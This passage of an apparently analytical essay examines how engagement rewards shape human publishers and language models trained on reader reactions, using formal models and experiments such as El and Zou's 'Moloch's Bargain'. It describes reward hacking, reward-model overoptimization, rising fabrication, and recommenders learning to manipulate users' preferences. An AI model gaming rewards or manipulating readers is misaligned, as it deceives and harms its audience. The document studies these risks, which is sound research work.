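Facebook spokesman Andy Stone replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people would exploit any optimization to some extent and that a team worked to limit the damage. In these replies, neither man disputed that publishers and parties had changed their posts.

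In spring 2020 Facebook stopped promoting civic and health posts based on the comments and shares they were likely to get as people reshared them. Early tests had shown that this reduced the spread of false content. Zuckerberg did not want to extend the change to other subjects if it reduced interactions. The spring change weakened one reward for divisive political posts before Guess and colleagues ran their experiment that autumn. Their comparison with a chronological feed therefore can't measure how much the original 2018 formula affected people.

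A BBC investigation, republished by MyJoyOnline, made more internal documents public in March 2026. In one, Facebook staff wrote that engagement-based ranking "tends to reward negativity". They expected some publishers to do the right thing and others to maximize profits at the expense of their audience's well-being. According to another document, the algorithms treated strong reactions to upsetting posts as a sign that users wanted more such posts.

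Ruofan Ding, who helped build TikTok's recommendation system from 2020 to 2024, told the BBC that engineers paid little attention to what posts contained and relied on safety teams to remove harmful ones. Meta, which owns Facebook, denied deliberately amplifying harmful content for financial gain, and TikTok called the whistleblowers' claims fabricated. The quoted documents support the claim that Facebook staff saw a harmful incentive, but they don't measure how many publishers responded to it.

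### When platforms pay for reactions

A writer who gains followers from a provocative post may not earn money from them. Payment programs make the reward explicit and can attract people who had no interest in the subject before. X began sharing revenue with creators in July 2023. Digiday reported that creators needed a premium subscription, at least 500 verified followers and five million organic views in three months, and that they could qualify by copying others or posting ragebait.

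At first, X paid creators a share of the revenue from adverts in the replies to their posts. In October 2024 it switched to paying for engagement by its Premium subscribers, as Nairametrics reported in *X changes payment model for creators globally focusing on premium user engagement* (2024). This gave creators a reason to cater to subscribers, whose tastes may differ from other readers'.

X later reduced payments for some of the behavior its program had made profitable. Accounts that put "BREAKING" on nearly every post were among those facing lower payments, according to Verdict. TechRepublic's *X Cuts Clickbait Payouts and Exposes a Creator Program Problem* points out that the eligibility rules still rewarded getting wide attention quickly. On September 8, 2026, X launched a replacement program that it said would favor quality over quantity. These changes suggest that X thought its payments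 were encouraging poor posts, though it may also have wanted to please advertisers.

Evidence from TikTok suggests that creators respond to what a program pays for. In 2023 TikTok introduced a program that paid only for videos longer than a minute. *Conspiracy theories and where to find them on TikTok* (2024) compared random samples of 10,000 videos from before and after the change. The number of long videos rose from 39 to 103, but the share of conspiracy videos stayed about the same. The program did not pay extra for conspiracy theories, so this is weak evidence about what would happen if a platform paid for angry replies.

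Several investigations have found payments to people who publish extreme or misleading material. Rafael Kahan's *תחקיר חושף* ("Investigation reveals") (Ynet, 2026) describes an Australian investigation which found that Meta had paid far-right activists and pages that spread conspiracy theories. *The Monetisation of Toxicity* (Bertaglia, Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2024) studied 20 controversial YouTube channels and found that some were highly toxic yet extensively monetized. Neither result establishes that payment attracted these people, because many may have posted for ideological reasons anyway.

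Evidence that engagement rewards attract new publishers is stronger when those publishers have no evident political motive. Tech and Social Cohesion's *When Polarization Pays* reports that the Spanish foundation Maldita found 550 TikTok accounts, run by individuals seeking growth, that posted AI-generated protest videos. A witness told a UK Parliament inquiry that advertising also funds fake news websites, which benefit from enraging content.

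Creators also act on their beliefs about algorithms, and those beliefs may be wrong. Shim and Jhaver (2026), in *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?*, asked 584 creators about different ways of handling hateful comments. Creators thought deleting the comments was best for safety but replying brought the most benefit from the algorithm. If they are right, the platform is rewarding them for continuing an argument they would be safer ending. Training an agent on actual reactions would not depend on such beliefs, because it would favor replying only if replying raised the measured reward.

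### What limits human writers, and what would limit a machine

Human writers usually have a reputation to protect. A newspaper that publishes something false or vicious can lose readers and advertisers, and a politician can lose voters. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* notes that on the Chinese platform Weibo, media accounts post more cautiously, while unverified users rely on emotional appeals to get reposted. An operator can abandon an automated account that becomes notorious and open another. A company whose agent writes under the company's name has a reputation to lose, but the agent will learn to protect it only if the developer penalizes complaints or lost customers in the reward.

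Some writers also held back out of conscience, though not always enough. BuzzFeed's staff disliked the posts they felt pressured to write, and Spanish parties said they tried to attack their opponents less harshly. Other people enjoy provoking anger, and in *Spiral of Silence* (2025), a formal model of content creation, toxic content increases when toxic users value negative reactions. A language model is restrained only by habits from its earlier training, which engagement training can gradually weaken. The Spanish parties knew they were writing attacks and could have stopped, but a language model's developers may not notice the change unless they measure hostility as well as engagement.

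Writing also takes effort. Upworthy commonly asked its editors for 25 headlines per story, and most writers would not write that many for every post. A language model can easily produce thousands of versions, but finding the best one still requires testing them on readers. At Upworthy's average click rate, an editor would need to show each of two headlines to about two million people to reliably detect a 2.3 percent difference between them. An agent that learned only from its own small audience would have the same problem. A reward model avoids it by pooling reactions to many texts.

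Slow feedback limits people more than it would limit an agent trained on engagement. A Twitter user learns mainly from a few posts a day and from whatever is visible in the feed, and may not notice when outrage is no longer rewarded. A model in training can learn from thousands of scored drafts, and from low scores as well as high ones. An agent should therefore adopt outrage faster than people do when it is rewarded, and abandon it faster when a platform changes the reward.

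Readers' tastes also change. Upworthy's later headlines received fewer clicks than its early ones, and the researchers think this may be because the style had lost its novelty. A newsroom that has built its staff and brand around one style may struggle to change it. An agent that keeps training on new reader reactions could switch styles as soon as the old one stopped working. If it were trained only on an old archive of clicks, it would keep writing headlines that readers had tired of.

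## Formal models of selecting content and of writing it

A ranking algorithm and a language model can optimize for the same reward and still fill a feed with different text. The size of the difference depends mostly on how rare the highest-reward text was initially and how far the developer lets the model change.

### Choosing a draft and changing the writer

Let x be a text and r(x) its reward, such as the number of reactions that a reward model predicts for it. A ranker's rule is simple:

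choice = the text x in the pool with the highest r(x)

If the pool holds n random drafts, this rule can make a text at most n times as likely to appear as it was in a single draft.

Training changes the writer's own probabilities. With the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, the goal, as *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (2025) sets it out, is to maximize

average reward − β × KL(p, p₀)

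Here p₀(x) is the probability that the original model writes x, and p(x) is the probability that the trained model does. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two are. It is the average of log(p(x)/p₀(x)) over the texts the trained model writes, and it is zero when the models are identical. β sets how heavily this divergence is penalized, so a smaller β lets the model change more.

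The model that best meets this goal writes each text with probability

p(x) = p₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) ÷ Z

where Z is the sum of p₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) over all possible texts, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof, a version of which appears in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), is short. Call this best model p*. For any model p, the goal works out to β log Z − β × KL(p, p*). The first term is the same for every p, and KL is never negative, so the maximum comes when KL is zero and p equals p*.

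Suppose that 90 percent of a model's drafts are neutral, 9 percent are indignant and 1 percent contain a fabricated claim, with rewards of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. At β = 0.5, exp(r/β) is 7.39 for neutral drafts, 20.09 for indignant ones and 54.60 for fabricated ones. Multiplying these by the starting shares gives 6.65, 1.81 and 0.55, which add up to a Z of about 9.0. Dividing each product by Z gives the shares in the third row below.

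| Source of the text | Neutral | Indignant | Fabricated | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One untrained draft | 90% | 9% | 1% | 1.055 |
| Best of ten untrained drafts | 34.9% | 55.6% | 9.6% | 1.373 |
| One draft after training at β = 0.5 | 73.9% | 20.1% | 6.1% | 1.161 |
| One draft after training at β = 0.2 | 25.9% | 31.5% | 42.6% | 1.584 |
| Best of ten drafts after training at β = 0.5 | 4.8% | 48.7% | 46.5% | 1.708 |

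At β = 0.5, the mean reward rises by only 10 percent, while fabrication becomes six times as common. When Batu El and James Zou trained language models on simulated audiences, they also found small gains alongside large relative increases in rare harms. A developer who tracked only the average could easily miss these increases.

The effects of training and selection also compound. A draft from the writer trained at β = 0.5 is about as likely to be fabricated as the best of six untrained drafts, and the best of ten such drafts is about as likely to be fabricated as the best of sixty untrained ones. An agent that learns from reactions and then posts to an engagement-ranked feed goes through both steps.

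For the same gain in reward, training can produce more fabrication than picking. Training at a β of about 0.27 gives the same mean reward as picking the best of ten untrained drafts, but 22 percent of the text is fabricated instead of 9.6 percent. Picking depends only on the order of the rewards, while training also depends on the size of the gaps between them. If fabrication earned a reward of 1.51, barely more than indignation, the best of ten would still be fabricated 9.6 percent of the time, but the writer trained at β = 0.5 would fabricate only 2.4 percent of its drafts.

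A ranker can show a higher share of fabricated posts than a trained writer produces. The top draft in a pool of 100 is fabricated 63 percent of the time, while the writer trained at β = 0.2 would fabricate about four posts in ten. But a pool of 100 contains one fabricated draft on average, so a ranked feed of ten posts would typically show that one and nine indignant ones. The writer could fabricate posts for any reader and on any subject, including subjects that hardly anyone has posted about.

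These figures assume that each kind of draft has a single fixed reward, that the reward model is right, and that training reaches the best possible model. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that many common training methods only approximate this goal. The values of β are meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

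The result reverses if fabrication earns less than other text. With a reward of 0.5, its share falls from 1 percent to 0.3 percent at β = 0.5 and to 0.04 percent at β = 0.2, and the best of ten drafts is fabricated only if all ten are. At β = 0.5, fabrication spreads only if its reward is above about 1.07, slightly more than neutral text earns, because the share of indignant text is also growing.

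A developer could deliberately lower the reward for fabrication, but an imperfect checker can then miss most of the fabrication that remains. Suppose a checker catches 80 percent of the original model's fabrications, always misses the same kinds, and subtracts 1.5 from the reward of those it catches. At β = 0.2, fabrication then makes up 13 percent of the output instead of 43 percent. The checker would flag only about three drafts in 10,000, because nearly all the remaining fabrications are of the kinds it misses.

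### When predicted reactions part from real ones

A writer that optimizes a predicted reward hard enough will find texts that the reward model scores too highly. Over-optimization occurs when the predicted reward keeps rising while the real reward levels off or falls.

The same three kinds of draft can show this. Suppose the reward model still gives fabricated drafts 2.0, but readers recognize the fabrication and the real reward is 0.5. The predicted mean reward is 1.06 before training, 1.16 after training at β = 0.5, and 1.58 at β = 0.2. The real mean rises from 1.04 to 1.07, then falls to 0.94, below its starting value.

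Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect with an artificial audience, because enough human ratings would have cost too much. A reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the readers. It compared 100,000 pairs of texts, and the researchers used most of these comparisons to train smaller reward models. They then optimized text against the small models and checked what the large one thought of the results. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two curves fitted the real reward:

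picking the best of n drafts: real reward = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: real reward = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method, the size of the small reward model and the amount of data. Under the first curve, the real reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at d = a/b. The researchers chose this curve using picks from up to 1,000 drafts, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000 drafts.

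Gao and colleagues found that the drift penalty worked like stopping the training early, because it limited how far the writer moved but did not increase the real reward gained from a given amount of movement. They warn that this may depend on their training settings. The finding does fit the formula, in which β slows every change that raises the predicted reward, whether or not readers would welcome the change.

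Training without a separate reward model doesn't solve the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the second curve also fits methods that train the writer directly on pairs of preferred and rejected texts. Writers with less capacity, or less room to drift from the starting model, relied more on simple features such as length. In engagement data, the word "BREAKING" might be such a feature.

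More data helps, but slowly. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive how the greatest achievable gain in real reward grows:

greatest gain ∝ √min(log M, K)

M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. When K is smaller than log M, the writer could safely drift further. When log M is smaller, extra drift brings no real gain and risks over-optimization. The researchers tested the dependence on data by using a 70-billion-parameter model in place of readers and varying M from 600 to 300,000. The square root of log M fitted the results closely. By the formula, this 500-fold increase in data raises the ceiling by only about 40 percent.

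A platform with billions of recorded reactions can therefore let a writer drift further than a small company with a few thousand ratings can before the predictions fail. But the extra data only bring the writer closer to what people react to, including posts they answer in anger. Aouad and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both treat the readers' reward as the goal, so their curves cannot show harm from the reactions themselves.

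### Writers who compete for the same readers

The formulas so far describe a single writer. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model several creators who compete for a platform's recommendation. Each creator chooses how much quality (q) to put into a post and how many tricks (g), such as a sensational headline or an insult. In the simplest version:

engagement = q + g

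reader's benefit = q − g/t + α

creator's cost = q + γg

Here t is the reader's tolerance for tricks, α is the benefit of a post with no effort in it, and γ, which is less than 1, is the effort that tricks take relative to quality. The reader leaves if the benefit falls below zero.

Competition pushes creators to add tricks until the reader is barely willing to stay. With α = 1, t = 2 and q = 1, a post can contain 4 units of tricks before the reader's benefit reaches zero. If quality q rises to 2, it can contain 6. Better posts therefore tend to contain more tricks, because readers will tolerate more in a post of higher quality.

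Immorlica and colleagues looked for this pattern in the Twitter posts that Milli and colleagues had collected. They used likes as a measure of quality and the author's anger as a measure of tricks. The correlation between the two across the ranked feeds was positive but weak, at 0.13. Likes are also a doubtful measure of quality, since people like some posts for attacking the other side.

If all readers have the same tolerance and α is positive, ranking by engagement leaves them worse off than recommending posts at random, because the tricks use up the benefit they would have had. With some mixtures of readers, ranking by engagement leaves them better off than random recommendations. When readers' tolerances differ widely, ranking by engagement can also produce less engagement for the platform than ranking by quality, because each creator may aim at one kind of reader and invest little in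 quality.

More encouragingly, the theory implies that when readers are equally tolerant of tricks, they get better posts if tricks take little effort, because creators then put less effort into tricks and more into quality. A language model can produce tricks with almost no effort. It may therefore write well and still leave its readers with nothing to gain from reading, so testing quality alone would not show whether engagement training had served them.

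A language agent can also write a separate version for each reader, which the creators in this theory cannot do. Suppose that tricks are free, q and α are both 1, and half of the readers have a tolerance of 1 and half a tolerance of 2. A single post earns the most engagement with tricks worth 2, which keeps every reader and yields an engagement of 3 per reader. With separate versions, the agent can use tricks worth 2 for the less tolerant readers and 4 for the more tolerant ones, which raises the average engagement to 4. The more tolerant readers get a benefit of 1 from the shared post but none from their separate version.

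*Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (Hron, Krauth and colleagues, 2022) studies whether creators should aim at the average taste or at a niche. Its ranker shows each user the posts closest to that user's tastes, with an adjustable amount of randomness. Creators make broadly appealing posts when there is a lot of randomness and specialize when there is little. An agent that writes for one reader at a time doesn't have to choose, because it can write for every niche.

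Hron and colleagues also explain that platforms have trouble measuring how creators respond to a new algorithm, because a platform cannot easily assign creators to separate test groups and creators take time to adapt. They propose simulating the response before launch. This would be easier for a language agent, because the developer can train a copy and compare what it writes with what the original writes.

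Readers can also push each other toward extremes without any change in what writers produce. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people saw a ranked list of ten news articles about the same event, two from each of five political positions. Participants clicked on one and could then like or share it. Each click added 1 to an article's popularity, a like or share added η more, and popular articles moved up the list for the next participant. A second setting, λ, reduced the influence of people from other political groups, to zero at λ = 1.

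The researchers first estimated people's habits from 432 participants whose lists did not depend on clicks. Other things being equal, an article was 9 percent more likely to attract a click than the one below it, so the top article was about twice as likely to attract one as the tenth. Participants preferred articles from their own side. Participants with extreme views liked or shared about half of what they clicked, compared with 30 to 40 percent for everyone else. At η = 100, an average click by an extreme participant therefore counts about 1.4 times as much as one by a participant who likes or shares 35 percent of what they click.

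In the main experiment, D'Ignazi and colleagues compared a shared list ranked by clicks alone with personalized lists that rewarded likes and shares heavily. With the personalized lists, left- and right-leaning participants clicked on extreme articles from their own side about 20 percent more, mostly in place of centrist news. In right-leaning participants' lists, extreme-right articles rose on average from around eighth place to around third.

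The experiment had 1,534 participants but only three independent lists for each topic and setting. Clicks on the same list influence one another, but most of the significance tests treat clicks or small blocks of clicks as independent, so their results may be too favorable. The researchers also changed personalization and the reward for likes together. Only the simulations separate their effects. In the simulations, personalization had the larger effect, especially on the gap between left and right.

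The articles never changed in this experiment. Training a separate writer on each group's reactions could add to the effect. Suppose that 1 percent of a model's posts attack one party, and that half of the readers give attacks a reward 0.5 higher than other posts while the other half give them one 0.5 lower. The average reward is then the same for attacks as for other posts, so a writer trained on the pooled reactions keeps attacks at 1 percent. At β = 0.2, a writer trained only on the first group raises them to 11 percent and one trained only on the second almost eliminates them, so attacks make up 5.5 percent of posts across the two audiences.

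### Readers whose tastes can change

All of these models take readers' tastes as given, but a system can also raise its score by making its readers easier to please. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether a system meant to maximize only its immediate reward will learn to do this. In one test, an agent chose each round between "defect", which earned half a point more in that round, and "cooperate", which earned a full point more in the next. Cooperating is harmless here, but it stands for any action that increases later reward by changing the conditions, such as shaping a reader's interests.

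Ordinary short-sighted training almost always led agents to defect, as intended. The researchers then trained many agents side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Agents in large groups now often learned to cooperate, although the reward for each round had not changed. In a toy news recommender, this kind of selection improved prediction accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests more and drove some kinds of user away sooner.

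A company does something similar when it tries several versions of an agent for a month and keeps the one with the most return visits, even if it trained each version only on immediate reactions. Krueger and colleagues found that moving agents between separate copies of the environment largely removed the problem in their simple tests, because an agent no longer benefited from its own earlier actions. This method did not work well in the news recommender.

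Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, measured the trade-off in a simulation. A recommender trained for long-term engagement scored 7.49 on engagement, compared with 5.71 for one that considered only the next click. Judged by the tastes users started with, the long-term recommender scored −0.08 and the other 1.99. Adding a penalty for shifting tastes raised the long-term recommender's score on users' original tastes to 6.21 but cut its engagement to 5.28. That is a loss of about 30 percent, which the researchers call slight but many companies would be reluctant to accept. The researchers also built the simulation so that users with certain tastes were more predictable, which gave the recommender a reason to shift users toward those tastes.

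How far ahead a system plans can determine whether it changes a user's preferences. In an example from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), a user named Bob dislikes conspiracy theories but would come to want them after seeing some. The system loses 100 points for showing him the first and gains 100 for each later one, so the strategy yields a net gain only if the system plans at least three steps ahead. The paper proves more generally that if a system can permanently move a user into a state with a higher average reward, it will do so once it plans far enough ahead.

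The generation formula shows how quickly this incentive can grow. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) derives the same formula for whole sequences of actions, where r is the total reward for the sequence. In Bob's case, we can set r to his points divided by 100 and assume that leaving him alone earns nothing. If the original model follows the conspiracy strategy in one conversation in 1,000, training at β = 0.5 leaves that share unchanged for conversations of two messages, but raises it to 29 percent for five messages and almost 100 percent for ten.

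Clickbait is the opposite case, because it gets a click now but reduces trust later. A system that optimizes only one step ahead therefore favors it, while one that optimizes further ahead can learn to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues note in the 2024 paper that YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. They compare eight possible goals for a system whose users' preferences can change, and conclude that each one either rewards unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious to be very useful.

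None of these results involves real people, who may be much harder to influence than Bob. One sitting of slanted video recommendations had little effect on political attitudes, but seven weeks of X's algorithm did shift opinions. If influence usually takes weeks, an agent that learns from single posts will rarely benefit from influencing people, but one that learns from months of return visits might.

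### What should grow and what should fade

The models lead to five predictions about language agents trained on engagement. Each prediction applies only where readers reward the style it concerns, which a test would have to establish first.

1. Because the writer supplies its own material, rare styles that earn high rewards should spread further in its output than in a ranked feed. Relative to the untrained model, the increase should exceed the 39 and 49 percent that two audits found for toxic posts, and it should be largest for the styles that were rarest at the start. The prediction fails if training clearly raises engagement but a rare, well-rewarded style grows by less than half.

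2. Writers trained on different readers should grow apart, and when readers' tastes are opposed, the writers together should produce more one-sided text than a single writer trained on everyone's reactions. If copies trained on opposed audiences end up no further apart than copies trained twice on the same audience, the prediction is wrong.

3. With enough pooled reactions, an agent should take up a rewarded style much faster than the Twitter users whose outrage Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues tracked, and drop it just as fast when the reward changes. A style that persists through further training on reactions that no longer reward it would count against this prediction.

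4. Training against harm should weaken the harms it covers. In the worked example, cutting fabrication in the original model from 1 percent to 0.01 percent means that training at β = 0.2 raises it to only 0.7 percent instead of 43 percent. Harms that the developer's checks miss should grow more than those they catch. The prediction fails if open abuse rises as much in a model trained to avoid it as in one without that training, given the same reward and the same β.

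5. Clickbait and provocation should fade as audiences tire of them, provided that the agent keeps learning and its reward includes return visits over weeks or months. If an agent trained on long-term return visits uses as many tricks as one trained on clicks, either fatigue is too weak to matter or the signal fails to record it. A fall in clickbait would not rule out harm, because the same long horizon makes it more worthwhile to change what readers want.

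## Experiments that trained language models on simulated audiences

Training a language model on live readers' reactions is slow and may expose those readers to harmful text. Researchers have therefore mostly simulated readers, using either a second language model or a formula that estimates how readers would react. Simulation makes training fast and cheap, but the model being trained can learn only from the kinds of reaction that the simulation can produce.

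### Twenty characters vote on two drafts

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had language models compete for simulated customers, voters and social media users. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B from Alibaba and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from Meta. Each message started from a real Amazon product description, congressional candidate's biography or news article. For each task, the researchers used 1,024 sources for training and another 1,024 for testing.

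The model wrote two messages from the same source. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, then played 20 readers based on short biographies of characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each reader commented on both messages and had to choose one, by buying the product, voting for the candidate or liking the post. The instructions for writing the messages required accuracy as well as success. For social media, they specified a post that would get the most likes "while staying faithful to the facts".

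El and Zou trained on these choices in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning discards the losing message and trains the model to imitate the winner. If a is the source, m_y is the message that most readers chose and p is the probability that the model gives to a text, the loss to minimize is

L(winners) = −average of log p(m_y | a)

Text feedback adds the readers' comments, t₁ to t₂₀:

L(winners and comments) = L(winners) − λ × average of [log p(t₁ | a, m₁, m₂) + … + log p(t₂₀ | a, m₁, m₂)]

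The model therefore also learns to predict what each reader will think of a pair of messages. The researchers set λ, the weight on the comments, to 1. Because there are twenty comments for every winning message, they probably dominate the training.

GPT-4o then checked the messages written from the test sources for five kinds of harm. Two of these checks are labeled "disinformation", but they test only whether a message contains a number or other quantitative claim missing from the source. They would therefore miss a false claim without a number and flag a true figure taken from elsewhere. In one case, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and a trained model wrote 80. The check for populism looks for charged phrases such as "take back".

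### Seventeen posts become forty-nine

In the table below, "contests won" is the share of comparisons that the trained model won against its untrained version. The other rows show the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged.

| Percent | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, winners | Qwen, winners and comments | Llama, untrained | Llama, winners | Llama, winners and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: contests won | – | 50.1 | 50.5 | – | 56.3 | 55.9 |
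| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Elections: contests won | – | 52.4 | 53.0 | – | 54.2 | 54.9 |
| Elections: populism | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Elections: figures not in the source | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Social media: contests won | – | 55.4 | 57.5 | – | 52.8 | 52.4 |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |
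| Social media: figures not in the source | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

In their abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, El and Zou report a 7.5 percent engagement boost alongside 188.6 percent more disinformation. Both results come from Qwen trained on winning posts and comments. The engagement boost means that Qwen's posts won 57.5 percent of their contests, 7.5 points above even, not that they collected 7.5 percent more likes. Disinformation rose from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. Llama, trained the same way, won 52.4 percent of its contests, but the number of its posts containing figures that weren't in the source fell from about 80 to 57.

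The abstract's other figures combine results from different runs. The 6.3 percent gain in sales comes from Llama trained on winners, whose misrepresentation rose by 5.7 percent. The 14.0 percent rise in misrepresentation comes from Llama trained on winners and comments. For elections, the gain in votes comes from Llama, while the increases in harm come from Qwen, which gained about half as many votes.

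The flagged harms also cannot explain most of the gains in sales and on social media. Llama trained on winners and comments won 55.9% of its sales contests, 5.9 points above half, while the share of its pitches that were flagged rose by only 0.3 points. Even if every extra flagged pitch had turned a certain loss into a certain win, those pitches would account for only 0.3 of the 5.9 points. By the same reasoning, posts with added figures account for at most 3.1 points of Qwen's 7.5-point gain on social media. Blocking these messages might therefore reduce a model's popularity only slightly, provided that the checks catch most of the harm. The trade-off between popularity and safety could be larger in elections, because the share of Qwen's speeches that were populist rose by more than its win rate did.

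El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second simulated audience, describing each reader only by age, sex, education, income, and whether they lived in an urban or rural area. This table shows the average change in each harm across both models and both training methods.

| Harm | Readers with character biographies | Readers with demographic profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | +29.1% | +18.0% |
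| Elections: populism | +9.8% | +19.3% |
| Elections: figures not in the source | +25.4% | 0.0% |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | +22.1% | −5.7% |
| Social media: figures not in the source | +71.1% | +9.2% |

Misrepresentation and populism rose in all eight runs that measured them, four with each audience. This consistency is better evidence than any single large percentage, and it supports the expectation that models trained on reactions to their adverts will shift toward overstated claims. But the increases were small. With the first audience, Qwen's misleading pitches rose from about 9 in 1,024 to at most 15.

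The results for added figures are much less stable. Qwen trained on winners and comments scored 4.79 percent with both audiences, but this was a rise of 189 percent with one and 77 percent with the other, because the untrained model scored 1.66 percent in one set of tests and 2.70 percent in the other. The untrained model's instructions did not mention the audience, so the gap between its scores is presumably due to chance. El and Zou's published standard deviations cover repeated runs of GPT-4o's checks, not repeated training, so they don't reflect this kind of variation.

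Selection alone also does not easily explain Qwen's largest increases. Copying the better of two drafts can at most double a rare style in one round, but Qwen's rate rose 2.4-fold when it trained only on winning posts. Either the starting rate of 1.66 percent was low by chance, or the model generalized from winning posts with accurate figures and began to invent figures where the source had none.

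The prediction that rare, well-rewarded styles should grow by at least half gets mixed support. Qwen's use of added figures grew by more than that in three of four runs, while Llama's fell in all four. Llama's result contradicts the prediction only if readers preferred posts with added figures, which El and Zou do not report.

### What a forced choice leaves out

A reader who must like one of two posts cannot ignore both, mute the author or write an angry reply. Audits linked hostile posts to replies more often than to any other reaction, and the ranking weights that Twitter published in 2023 counted one reply as much as 27 likes.

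Suppose 9 of 20 readers would like a post attacking a politician and the other 11 would write furious replies, while a milder post would get 11 likes and no replies. In a forced choice, the milder post wins by 11 to 9, so training makes attacks less likely. Under the 2023 weights of 0.5 per like and 13.5 per reply, the attack earns 9 × 0.5 + 11 × 13.5 = 153 points and the milder post earns 5.5, so training on the same readers' reactions would make attacks more likely.

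The choice is also artificial in other ways. Both posts concern the same news story, so the writer cannot gain by finding a more exciting subject. The simulated readers cannot leave the platform or remember that the last post was misleading. In the social media task, the prompt shows them the two posts without the article, so they are unlikely to notice an invented figure.

Asking readers to compare two posts and explain their choice is arguably closer to measuring stated preference than to logging reactions in a feed. Some harms still grew, which is a warning for developers who hope to avoid the problems of engagement by asking people what they prefer. But the experiment cannot test the audits' central question, whether engagement signals themselves favor hostility. None of GPT-4o's five checks measured hostility. The closest, for populism, would flag an attack on "the system" but could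 miss an insult.

### Readers reduced to a formula

Coppolillo, Cinus and colleagues (2024), in *Engagement-Driven Content Generation with Large Language Models*, replaced the simulated readers with a rule. Each user in an artificial network has an opinion x between 0 and 1, and a sentiment classifier gives each post a score s on the same scale. A user who sees the post engages with it if

|s − x| ≤ 0.2

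The post then reaches that user's followers, who apply the same rule. The reward is the square root of the number of engaged users multiplied by a readability score. The researchers used this reward to train Gemma-2B, a small Google model, with the usual penalty for drifting from the original model.

Before this training, the model tended to write positive text. Afterward, it wrote with whatever sentiment would spread furthest in the network, including negative sentiment where most users held negative opinions. In those networks, its posts reached more simulated users than posts by GPT-4o or the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, neither of which had been trained on the network's reactions.

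Most runs on artificial networks succeeded within 80 training steps of eight posts each, or 640 posts in total. A person who tweets ten times a week would need more than a year to write that many. This fits the prediction that an agent will adopt a rewarded style faster than human writers do. Coppolillo and colleagues did not reverse the network's opinions afterward, so the experiment cannot show whether the model would drop the style as quickly.

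They also used real follower networks from 2016 Twitter debates about Brexit and Italy's constitutional referendum. When they trained on the whole Brexit network, the text drifted toward the camp with more prominent users. They then trained separate copies on the opposing camps, and the copies' sentiment moved apart, as predicted for writers trained on different readers.

The rule makes that result almost inevitable. If opinions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a single post can engage at most 40 percent of users, so a writer does best by picking a side. Users never engage with posts they disagree with, so the model could not have learned to provoke opponents. The classifier also measures sentiment rather than political position. One post written for the Leave camp merely called Brexit a turning point and invited readers on a "historical journey".

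### Imitating the comments people liked

In *Characterizing AI Manipulation Risks in Brazilian YouTube Climate Discourse*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2025) collected 2.7 million comments on Brazilian videos about climate change. They trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on emotional comments from the most-liked tenth and another on emotional comments chosen at random. The likes came from real users, but the models' output was not tested on real readers.

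The researchers estimated how many likes a generated comment would get by finding the most similar real comment and using its like count. The estimate was 7.25 likes for the copy of the model trained on well-liked comments and 2.20 for the other copy. When they averaged the counts of the two most similar comments instead, the estimates were 4.88 and 2.07. The copy trained on well-liked comments scored higher with both methods, but the size of its advantage depends heavily on a few popular comments.

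Climate denial did not produce a similar gain. Copies trained on comments that accepted climate change had an estimated 3.23 likes, compared with 1.91 for denial and 2.37 for extreme denial. Dong and colleagues describe the extreme comments as highly engaging, but 2.37 is barely above the 2.20 for ordinary emotional comments. The comparison is rough because each kind of comment had its own reference set. Still, the result is a counterexample to the idea that any engagement signal rewards extreme positions. Training on likes would not push a writer toward denial if readers gave denial few likes.

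In the same data, emotional comments tended to attract likes, whereas informative comments attracted replies. A reward that favored replies might therefore make a writer of climate comments more informative rather than more hostile.

The copy trained on random comments is an important control, because imitating social media can do harm without any reward for engagement. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) reports that training on posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, made models less truthful, and that training on the same amount of Reddit text reduced truthfulness about as much. El and Zou trained their models on the models' own drafts, which should carry less of this risk, but they had no comparison copy trained on drafts chosen at random. Comparing against such a copy would separate the harm caused by the readers' choices from the harm caused by the extra training.

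### Manipulation aimed at 2 percent of users

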